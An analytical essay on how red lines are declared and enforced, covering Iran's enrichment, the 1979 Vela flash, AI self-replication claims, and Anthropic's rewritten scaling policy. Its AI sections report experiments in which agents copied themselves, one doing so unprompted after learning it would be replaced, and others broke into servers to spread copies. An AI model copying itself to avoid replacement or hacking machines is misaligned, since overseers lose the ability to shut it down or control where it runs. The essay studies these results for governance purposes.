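Eric Brewer, a former American official, and Nicholas Miller, Altman's co-author, argued for a single American red line at 90 per cent enrichment. Judged against the four flaws, this line has the advantages of being precise and less arbitrary than most. Governments already recognise 90 per cent as weapons grade, and a country with no bomb programme has little reason to enrich uranium that far.

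Only inspectors can reliably measure Iran's enrichment level. If Iran expelled them and then enriched to 90 per cent, it would cross the line without anyone knowing. Brewer and Miller therefore wanted the United States to treat the loss of inspection as a crossing. This rule removes the benefit of hiding enrichment and means the United States does not have to prove what Iran did in secret. The need for such proof had delayed the White House over Syria.

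But inspectors can also lose access gradually. Iran stopped applying the more intrusive inspection rules in February 2021, removed 27 cameras in June 2022, and barred about a third of the most experienced inspectors in September 2023. None of these steps ended inspection, but each reduced what outsiders knew. A declarer who adopts the rule has to specify which access it can't do without, or it will face gradual cuts to monitoring instead of gradual increases in uranium enrichment.

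The 90 per cent enrichment line is also incomplete. Iran could stockpile uranium enriched to 60 per cent without crossing it, and the line did not cover weapon design. *Blocking the Breakout* (2024), by JINSA, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, reports that American and Israeli officials disclosed in June 2024 that Iran was modelling nuclear weapons on computers. The United States reportedly responded with a private warning.

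Lebovic objects to the search for the right numerical limit. He thinks people who argue about enrichment percentages and uranium stockpiles are really arguing about what Iran wants, and that the measurements distract from that question. Japan and South Korea have more developed nuclear industries than Iran but cause far less alarm, because few people think they intend to threaten anyone. Similarly, during the Cold War, Americans argued over missile counts, then stopped caring about them once they changed their minds about Soviet intentions, though the Soviet arsenal had hardly changed.

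Lebovic is probably right that intentions explain who draws red lines against whom. But intentions make a poor red line because nobody can inspect them, whereas a sceptical official can at least check a number. In Iraq, Lebovic's own example, American intelligence agencies were so sure in 2002 that Saddam Hussein wanted forbidden weapons that they read thin evidence as proof that he had them.

### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

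In May 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. The agency's rule of thumb is that about 42 kilograms of this uranium is enough for one bomb if enriched further. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow.

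In his statement of 13 June, which the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) reprinted, Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken steps to turn it into weapons. The first claim agrees with the inspectors' figures, but the second was contested. In March the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the programme he had suspended in 2003. Trump said in June that she was wrong.

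The attack comes closest to enforcing "no weapons capability". Obama's line doesn't explain it, because American intelligence didn't believe Iran was building a weapon. Nor does the 90 per cent line, because the highest level inspectors had ever found was 83.7 per cent, in a few particles in early 2023, which Iran called accidental. But even the capability line doesn't explain the date, since Iran had held enough uranium for several bombs for more than two years.

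Other reasons better explain when Israel attacked. It had destroyed much of Iran's air defence in October 2024 and had badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah. Trump had also given Iran sixty days to agree to a new deal, and Israel attacked on the sixty-first. If Iran had been stronger, Israel might well have waited longer, even with the same stockpile. An opponent can't safely conclude that a line has been dropped because it has gone unenforced for years, since the declarer may be waiting until enforcement is easier.

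The strikes also ended most of the inspection that any future line would depend on. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and the agency could no longer verify where the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was. Under Brewer and Miller's rule, that would have counted as a new crossing. The first response was diplomatic, with Britain, France and Germany triggering the return of United Nations sanctions that September. By late February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on a larger scale, nobody outside Iran could measure its stockpile against any limit. The American and Israeli leaders' reasons for attacking went well beyond uranium and included Iran's missiles.

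Pakistan kept its American aid after enriching uranium to 90 per cent, while Iran was bombed after enriching to 60 per cent. Chellaney (2026), in *America's double standard on nuclear Islamism*, attributes the difference to Pakistan being a security partner and Iran an adversary. The two countries also differed legally, since Iran had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Pakistan had not. But American law forbade aid to Pakistan, and Reagan found a way round it. How much the United States stood to lose by responding seems to explain more about these two cases than the wording of the lines or the quality of the evidence.

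### The flash of September 1979

Washington believed Pakistan had crossed a limit but excused the crossing because of the downsides of responding. The Vela case raises the possibility that such downsides can also affect whether a government believes a crossing happened.

The United States launched its Vela satellites to watch for violations of the 1963 treaty that bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They looked for a double flash. A nuclear explosion in the air gives off a very short burst of light, dims while the shock wave hides the fireball, and then brightens again. On 22 September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash from somewhere around the South Atlantic. According to *Double Flash* (Krzyzaniak, 2019), Vela satellites had recorded 41 double flashes before that, all from known nuclear tests. President Carter wrote in his diary that night that it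 was either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, "or nothing".

At first most officials thought the flash was a nuclear test. The CIA consulted a small group of scientists, who judged the signal consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere (Burr and Cohen, 2016, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*). Richard Garwin, a physicist in the group, said he would bet two to one that it was a test.

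Aircraft then sampled the air and found no fallout. Scientists in New Zealand thought they had detected some in rainwater, but they were mistaken. Seismic records provided no supporting evidence either. The satellite was ten years old and more than two years past its design life, and the signal had some unusual features.

In late October Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, appointed eight outside scientists to review the signal, chaired by Jack Ruina, an MIT engineering professor. The panel concluded in the spring of 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, and more likely came from sunlight reflecting off debris after a small meteoroid hit the satellite. Garwin, now a member of this panel, signed the report. Another member, Wolfgang Panofsky, later compared the result to the Scottish verdict of "not proven".

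Many intelligence officials disagreed. The Naval Research Laboratory studied underwater sound recordings and traced a signal typical of nuclear explosions at sea to the area of South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations". Cohen and Burr write in *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* that the CIA put the probability of a test at 90 per cent or more.

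The US Director of Central Intelligence's *The 22 September 1979 Event* (1979) is not separate evidence of a test. It discusses who might have tested a bomb but assumes that somebody did, because the National Security Council had asked for that assumption. Later research has favoured a test. *The Vela Incident*, an article on Space.com, describes a 2017 study in which Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer found the flash consistent with a nuclear explosion and noted that the panel had never presented a model of its meteoroid theory. The government has still not published a conclusion.

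### What a finding would have required

If the flash was a test, Israel was the most likely suspect, perhaps with South African help. South Africa probably didn't yet have a bomb to test. Weiss (2018), who worked for Senator John Glenn at the time of the flash, writes that an Israeli test would have violated the 1963 treaty, which Israel had ratified. It would also have required Washington to cut off military assistance under a 1977 American law that Glenn had sponsored.

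Carter had brokered the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months earlier, and he faced an election the next year. Burr and Cohen think that sanctions on Israel would have been a political catastrophe for him. Fairewinds' *Flash from the past* points out that openly ignoring a test would also have been awkward, because his administration had just cut off aid to Pakistan over a secret nuclear programme. He could avoid both problems only if there had been no test.

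Several details support the suspicion that this affected the inquiry. Press limited the panel to technical questions and asked it to consider natural causes and false alarms. According to Alden Mullins, a weapons-laboratory analyst, Ruina told him years later that his own job had been to look for "any other explanation than a nuclear explosion". When Ruina passed on information from an Israeli missile expert that suggested a test, officials dismissed it. Weiss remembers a senior State Department official warning him that he would destroy his reputation if he kept calling the event a test.

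There is also substantial evidence against the suspicion. Richard Muller, the panel's youngest member, told a reunion of officials and scientists in 2019 that he had seen no political pressure, and that people who knew his colleagues would find the idea laughable. He also denied that Ruina's remark spoke for the rest of the panel. The missing fallout was a real difficulty for the view that the flash was a nuclear test. John Deutch, then a senior official at the Department of Energy, had asked for a search of intercepted communications, which found nothing. Forty years later he still believed that no test had taken place. The air force took several days to send aircraft, a delay described at the 2019 meeting as "chillingly bad". The delay makes the absence of fallout weaker evidence against a test, but it looks more like incompetence than a cover-up.

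John Despres, who had been the CIA's officer for nuclear proliferation, offered an explanation that doesn't require anyone to have been dishonest. He said action required much stronger proof than the intelligence could supply, and since this suited everyone, nobody had to apply pressure. The earlier formula for when to respond shows how that could work. If the declarer loses 50 by ignoring a real crossing (the audience cost), 45 by responding, and a further 30 if the alarm is false, it should act only when the probability of a real crossing is above 75/80, or about 94 per cent. With these invented numbers, a declarer could accept the CIA's estimate of 90 per cent and still do nothing.

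Carter's diary suggests that something like this happened. In February 1980, a month after the panel had reached its tentative conclusions, he wrote of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb. He seems to have come to believe this himself while his White House relied on a panel that doubted it. That is some evidence that the political consequences affected what the administration was prepared to say. It is weaker evidence that they affected the panel's reasoning, because honest scientists could have reached the same conclusions from a poor signal and no fallout. AI companies are open to the same suspicion when they choose the reviewers and the question for a test that could delay a product.

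Even so, the test ban suffered little visible harm. Israel didn't claim a right to test in the atmosphere, South Africa denied everything, and there has been no known atmospheric test since China's last one in October 1980. When governments negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests in the 1990s, they also agreed on a worldwide network of stations to sample the air and listen for explosions in the ground and the oceans. The treaty has never entered into force, but most of the network is running, and all the countries that signed can see its data. In 1979, by contrast, the US government held the best evidence of a test and would also have had to punish it, and the navy's study of the ocean recordings is still secret.

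## The 2024 claim that AI had crossed the self-replication line

A government backed every red line described so far, even if it sometimes looked for reasons not to act. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists drew a red line against AI systems that can copy themselves, but nobody had to enforce it. That December, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems had already crossed it. Critics called the result trivial, and no government or company appears to have acted on it.

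### The Beijing statement

The scientists, who included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines, the first against any AI system able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The other four concern seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks, and deceiving developers or regulators.

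The Beijing signatories wanted governments to register the most powerful models, countries to open their markets only to those that met shared standards, and developers to have to show that their systems wouldn't cross the lines. But they didn't name any government, company or agency that had to do these things, and they attached no penalty or pause to crossing a line.

On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The scientists also wanted tests to be ready before any system came close to crossing a line, but there was still no agreed test when the Fudan report appeared nine months later.

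### Two models that copied themselves

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion. The researchers connected each model to agent software that let it run commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself on that computer, and then left it alone. In ten attempts each, the system using Qwen succeeded nine times and the one using Llama five times.

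An attempt counted as a success if the system started a second AI system that could do everything the first could, kept running, and didn't depend on the first. The researchers first saw this happen between two computers on a local network. For safety, they ran the later trials on a single isolated machine.

Neither model ever refused. One system failed after it identified a possible conflict between programs and shut down the one running its own model. In three of its attempts, the Llama system did not find a way to copy itself.

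In another test, the researchers added code that told the system to copy itself whenever it received a shutdown signal, and it did so before shutting down. They present this as avoiding shutdown, but the system did not come up with that idea itself.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate. With five successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 76 per cent. That hardly matters for the Beijing line, which is about what a system can do, so one genuine success is enough to cross it.

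OpenAI and Google had recently tested more capable models and reported the lowest level of risk. Pan and colleagues had slightly improved the agent software, which made the model list what it was missing and plan three steps ahead. In their follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) complain that the companies published too little about their software for anyone to repeat the companies' tests. They also report self-replication in 11 of 32 systems, including one whose model had only 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer.

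The follow-up describes one trial in which the system copied itself to another server without being asked to. It had read a notice that its operators would soon replace it with a newer version, and an instruction to keep operations running during the upgrade. This result is more worrying than the original one, but it comes from a single trial, and the instruction to keep operations running pointed towards copying.

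### Copying compared with spreading

Hardly anyone disputed that the systems had made copies. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter with a technical background called *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* a "nothing-burger" because the systems had only copied files and run a script on a machine they already controlled. Others pointed out that the researchers had left ready-made scripts on the machine, that computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, and that anyone who found one of these copies could easily turn it off. To spread, a system would have to get new computers by earning money or breaking in.

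Some commenters defended the alarm. One argued that other researchers had just shown models trying to copy themselves elsewhere to avoid replacement, and that the Fudan result now showed models were able to copy themselves. Another thought the paper contained nothing new for people who followed the field but might do some good by reaching people who dismissed the idea as science fiction.

Pan and colleagues defend the claim most fully in their 2025 paper, where they argue for a "literal definition" of self-replication. On this view, a system replicates itself if it makes a separate, working copy with no human help. Getting hold of computers is a different ability, which a system may not need because people already give AI agents access to other machines.

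Whether the two systems crossed the Beijing line depends on what "approval" and "assistance" mean. The researchers asked for the copies, which looks like approval, but a system that can copy itself when told to can presumably also do it without permission. The researchers gave no assistance during the trials, but they had supplied the computer, the software and the model files. If that counts as assistance, a system can't cross the line until it finds a computer for itself, which is roughly what the critics wanted. If it doesn't, any system that is good at installing software may already have crossed the line.

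The second reading fits the sentence better, because the statement doesn't mention money, hacking or survival. So the defenders were probably right about the wording, but the critics had the better argument about danger, since a copy on a machine that its owners control does little harm. Altman and Miller would call such a line imprecise. Imprecision in the nuclear lines they studied let violators deny a crossing, but here it had the unusual effect of letting researchers report a crossing that many people thought harmless.

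### Stricter definitions

METR had proposed a more demanding standard a year before the Fudan paper. Its *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) introduced "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and cope with unfamiliar problems. A system with this ability might earn money through freelance work or crime, buy computing power, install itself there, and change its plan when something failed. METR didn't require the system to be able to steal its own weights from its developer. The four agents METR tested could complete only the easiest of twelve related tasks, though METR warned that this didn't rule out the ability in the next generation of models.

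The companies used similar standards. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI reserved its top risk level, "Critical", for models that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction", escape despite current security, or do AI research entirely on their own. OpenAI committed not to develop a model further if its safeguards couldn't bring the risk below that level. Unlike the Beijing line, this one had a specific organization responsible for it and a stated consequence for crossing it.

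The first Fudan paper describes OpenAI's Critical risk as "self-replication with minimal human instruction". This leaves out the requirements to make a profit and survive in the wild, which critics found missing from the experiment. The 2025 paper quotes OpenAI's wording in full.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a benchmark called RepliBench, which breaks replication into stages and tests each one separately. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that banks require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines self-replication as models creating copies of themselves without an explicit prompt to do so. The main Fudan trials wouldn't meet that definition, because each began with such a prompt.

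| Definition | Must the system get its own computers? | Must it survive outside a prepared setting? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Fudan trials, 2024 | No, the researchers supply them | No, the copy only has to run independently |
| METR's replication and adaptation, 2023 | Yes | Yes, by adapting to new problems |
| OpenAI's "Critical" level, 2023 | Implied by "profitably survive" | Yes, "in the wild" |
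| RepliBench, 2025 | Tested separately, in simplified form | Tested separately, in simplified form |

Someone can therefore report a crossing under the first two definitions while a company truthfully reports that its own models are nowhere near one.

### Replication tests up to 2026

On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The Fudan systems had installed themselves quite often, which suggests that the prepared machine made installation much easier. AISI still thought replication unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing.

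Other researchers tested for persistence and motive. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) required copies to persist and to work in different computing environments, and found that models had trouble keeping track of what they were doing. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) put 21 agents in realistic workplace situations without telling them to replicate. More than half tried to replicate under pressure when they had access to a computer cluster. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 technical report, uses almost the same definition of replication and adds a scenario in which an automatic process keeps shutting down the agent's services.

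The research group Palisade then addressed the critics' main objection, that the systems never had to break into anything. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) set up servers with deliberate security flaws and told each AI agent to break into one and install a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of the attempts in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. These agents had no access to their own weights and copied one of Alibaba's models instead, so they weren't strictly replicating themselves. But an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters did copy itself, in 33 per cent of attempts.

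In one demonstration, the researchers gave that model a single instruction and didn't intervene again. It copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy breaking into the next machine.

An AI that can copy itself will spread only if each copy makes, on average, more than one working successor before somebody shuts it down. At a success rate of 33 per cent, a copy needs more than three attempts to reach that average, while at 81 per cent two are enough. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy that went unnoticed for a day would have time for many attempts.

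But the success rates were measured on easy targets. The servers had no defences beyond the flawed program, they kept passwords in places where real servers rarely do, and the researchers told the agent which server to attack. The servers also had powerful graphics chips, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they didn't test whether an agent could do it. They tested no models newer than spring 2026, so current models probably do better.

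In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small models might be months away from copying themselves onto household devices. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* gives smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes as examples. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters still struggled to complete the whole process, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Critics replied that Anthropic had simplified the experiments and run the controlling model elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Much the same argument had followed the Fudan paper, but this time the warning came from a leading developer.

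### What became of the line

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments listed autonomous replication without human permission among the capabilities that could pose severe risks. None of them is known to have responded to the Fudan paper, which appeared seven months later. Meta and Alibaba, whose two models the paper tested, had not published a threshold for replication, and they couldn't have recalled the models because people had already downloaded them.

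Companies that did have such thresholds weakened them. Anthropic's first safety policy made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company reduced it to a "checkpoint" that didn't require them, and in 2026 it removed replication from the thresholds for that level of safeguards, according to Air and colleagues. The 2024 change came two months before the Fudan paper, so the paper can't have caused it.

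In April 2025, four months after the paper, OpenAI moved autonomous replication to its new "Research Categories", which cover risks that could be severe but didn't yet meet its criteria for close tracking. As a result, replication no longer holds up a release. OpenAI said it was still working out how the harm would happen and how to test for it. That is a fair reason to study the problem further, but a weaker reason to remove this check on releases in the meantime, especially as AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for replication abilities, the same month.

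Fortune (2025) reported that some observers praised the same update for its stronger emphasis on autonomous replication. Both views have some basis. The update made replication more visible by moving it from a broader category into its own entry, but replication no longer affected what OpenAI could release.

Later lists of red lines still included replication but changed the wording. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), published three months after the Fudan paper, members of an expert council wrote that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". This wording prohibits the act of replication rather than the ability, which the Beijing statement had prohibited. The council included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had earlier argued for forbidding even failed attempts because they show unacceptable intent.

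A ban on the act is less likely to apply to a system that is merely good at installing software, but it gives no warning until a system has made a copy or tried to. The council also left open whether the Fudan systems had crossed its line. It mentioned "unauthorized self-replication" as well as autonomous copying, and the Fudan systems had copied themselves autonomously but with permission. It added that listing a line didn't imply that AI had crossed it. A 2025 appeal to governments, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, mentions a ban on autonomous replication only as a possibility, according to the encyclopaedia article *Global call for AI red lines*.

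### No owner, or a weak claim?

The lack of response has two plausible explanations. One is that nobody was responsible for the line, so nobody would lose support by ignoring a crossing. The other is that the claim was weak.

The weak claim and the lack of an owner both fit the earlier formula for when a declarer responds. A weak claim means a low q, the audience's belief that a crossing happened. If no one owns the line, the audience cost a is zero for everyone, so doing nothing has no expected cost even if the whole world is certain that a system crossed it. This includes the scientists who signed the Beijing statement, because they hadn't promised to do anything themselves.

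The lack of an official response to the December 2024 claim could be explained by weak evidence or by the fact that no one was responsible for enforcing the line. The Palisade results are a better test of these explanations, because they answered the main objection to the earlier claim while the Beijing line still had no one to enforce it. If weak evidence had been the only problem, the stronger evidence should have brought at least some official response. None is known, which favours the second explanation. This isn't conclusive, because a sceptic can still object that the targets were easy, and because Anthropic and OpenAI had already loosened their own thresholds.

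Red lines did affect conduct when an organization was responsible for them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested their own models for replication and published their reasons for thinking the models fell short, which gave outsiders an official answer to dispute. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether the Fudan systems had crossed the Beijing line, so researchers and forum commenters were left to debate it.

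But having an owner didn't protect a red line for long. The companies had the authority to interpret their thresholds, and they used it to downgrade them, with little visible loss of support.

The claim's weakness is probably enough to explain why specialists paid it little attention in 2024. It doesn't explain why there is still no agreement on what would count as a crossing, two years later and with much stronger evidence. A better explanation is that no government or company had declared the line. One that had would have needed to respond to the Fudan claim, most easily by saying what the systems still couldn't do.

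## Anthropic: from "cannot rule out" to a rewritten policy

Nobody was responsible for the Beijing line on self-replication, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was responsible for its own thresholds. When it couldn't tell in May 2025 whether a new model had crossed one, it applied the promised safeguards anyway. Nine months later it withdrew its promise that, whatever its competitors did, it would hold back models whenever its safeguards fell short. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model, although no threshold appears to have required that.

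### How the thresholds worked

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025, pairs capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Every model had to meet ASL-2, the baseline. ASL-3 added protection against persistent attempts to misuse a model and against theft of its weights by criminals, terrorists and most other attackers. ASL-4 was meant to protect the weights from states, but Anthropic had not yet worked out the details.

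There were two thresholds for weapons and two for AI research:

- **CBRN-3** (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear): the model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
- **CBRN-4**: the model can substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.
- **AI R&D-4**: the model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.
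- **AI R&D-5**: the model can dramatically accelerate AI progress.

The first version of the policy relied on tests that Anthropic specified in advance. From October 2024 the company instead had to make the case that each model was well short of every threshold. If it couldn't, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which made precautionary activation compulsory. Anthropic noted that for a long period it might be unable to rule out a crossing even though a model wasn't demonstrably close to a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, then reported it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

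The pause commitment covered models in training. If one became as capable as a model that needed ASL-3 security before that security was ready, Anthropic promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". For a model already in use, Anthropic could block certain answers as a stopgap or, if that wasn't enough, withdraw the model. It expected to need the harsher measures rarely. The commitment therefore never required a pause if Anthropic built the safeguards in time.

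### The first precautionary activation

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model. The main concern was biological weapons.

In one of the tests, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the safety report Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4, participants who had only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was below both figures, but Anthropic thought it too close to 2.8 to rule out a crossing. The trial measured only written plans, so it couldn't show whether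 the same people would have succeeded in a laboratory, where Karnofsky and others expect novices to have the most trouble.

In a February 2026 post, Anthropic (2026) called this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

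The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Vetted users, such as biologists, could apply for exemptions. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the filters and tightened the security of the model's weights. It later judged the expense reasonable and reported that some competitors had introduced similar filters against biological weapons misuse.

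Judging by the response, this red line had real force. Anthropic did what it had promised, even though the evidence fell well short of proof. One possible reason, based on the earlier formula for when a declarer responds, is that a fairly undemanding response is worthwhile even if a crossing is unlikely.

Anthropic had, however, relaxed the security requirement eight days before it released the model. Version 2.2 no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders, defined as staff who had access to the systems holding the weights or could request it. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through people getting past the filters than through theft. That argument is sensible for biological weapons, but the timing will naturally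 make people wonder whether Anthropic could have met the original requirement. In March 2025 Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it reached ASL-3 with ASL-4 still largely undefined.

### Asking staff whether a model could replace them

The threshold for automating AI research was harder to judge. At first, Anthropic could rule out a crossing by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, since such a model certainly couldn't replace a researcher. As models got better at these tasks, Anthropic could no longer rule out a crossing this way.

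When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests for this ability. Anthropic said in the model's safety report that it based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that, with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) stated that Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but admitted that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

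Asking staff made some sense, because the threshold refers to a job at Anthropic and few outsiders know what that job involves. But 16 people is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, a result of zero would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing. More seriously, the respondents worked for the company whose product depended on the answer. The survey also fits poorly with version 2.2, which required Anthropic to run "empirical tests that provide strong evidence" that a model lacked the necessary skills. If a survey of opinion doesn't meet that standard, Anthropic should have acted as though the model had crossed the threshold, as it did with biological weapons.

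Declaring a crossing would have changed little in practice. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It had promised such a report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic therefore did much of what a crossing required while maintaining that none had happened.

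### What version 3.0 took out

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

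The table compares what a crossing required of Anthropic before and after the rewrite.

| Capability | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make a known type of weapon | ASL-3 safeguards | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for chemical and biological weapons only |
| Helping expert teams to make worse weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected | ASL-3 protections over a wider range of uses; stronger ones recommended to the industry |
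| Replacing an entry-level AI researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case on misaligned goals | No separate threshold; regular reports cover the risk of sabotage |
| Dramatically speeding up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Security research, full logging of AI development and published reports; security against states recommended to the industry |
| Any of these, with the required safeguards missing | Restrict the model or pause training | Delay only in certain competitive situations |

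Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are explicitly not "hard commitments", and with Risk Reports every three to six months. Anthropic must have an outside expert review a Risk Report if the report covers a model that can dramatically accelerate research and its public version leaves out important information.

The remaining commitments to delay depend on competitors. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is about to, it will delay as long as it needs to make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until it matches them. Neither condition is likely to hold often, because the leading American companies are usually only months apart and a single careless competitor cancels the second commitment.

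The change to the entry-level researcher threshold matters less than it first appears, because Anthropic must now write about misaligned goals even before a model crosses it. The larger loss is at the higher threshold, for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic had promised security against states before it trained or used such a model, and it now promises research into that security.

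### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was the zone of ambiguity around its thresholds. It had hoped that on reaching a threshold it could show governments and other companies the evidence and persuade them to act, but it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by others. The second was that the US federal government had shown little interest in regulating AI safety. The third was that the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. As an example, it cited the view of the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

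The first reason explains a limit of precautionary activation. A company that adds safeguards because it can't rule out a crossing protects its own users, but it gives others nothing definite to respond to. A competitor can reasonably answer that nobody has shown the danger is real. In the earlier formula, the company may act when q, its degree of belief that a crossing happened, is 0.2, while a competitor or legislature facing much larger losses from acting would need a q closer to 1.

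The expense of the later safeguards and competitive pressure explain much better than ambiguity why Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause. The old policy already contained a rule for ambiguous results, which had worked in May 2025. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors were racing ahead.

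Anthropic has kept the safeguards it could manage and withdrawn the promise that might have forced it to stop. This resembles, at least in one respect, how the United States treated Pakistan's enrichment. It kept to its warnings when little was at stake but found a way around them when acting on them would have required a major sacrifice.

### Was the old promise binding?

Critics of the rewrite replied that Anthropic's own staff had described the policy as binding. In October 2023, for example, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's essay *RSPs are pauses done right* presented such policies as a practical way to get companies to stop at dangerous capabilities. People may have joined the company or opposed stricter laws because they believed that. The policy itself encouraged the belief. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing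 catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and called the safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

Anthropic also knew about competition when it made the promise, since it was already racing other companies. It wrote in 2026 that it had expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to build alone. It had hoped that governments would help by then.

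Chris Painter of METR, which had developed the idea of such policies, raised a different worry with *Time*. He feared that without firm thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

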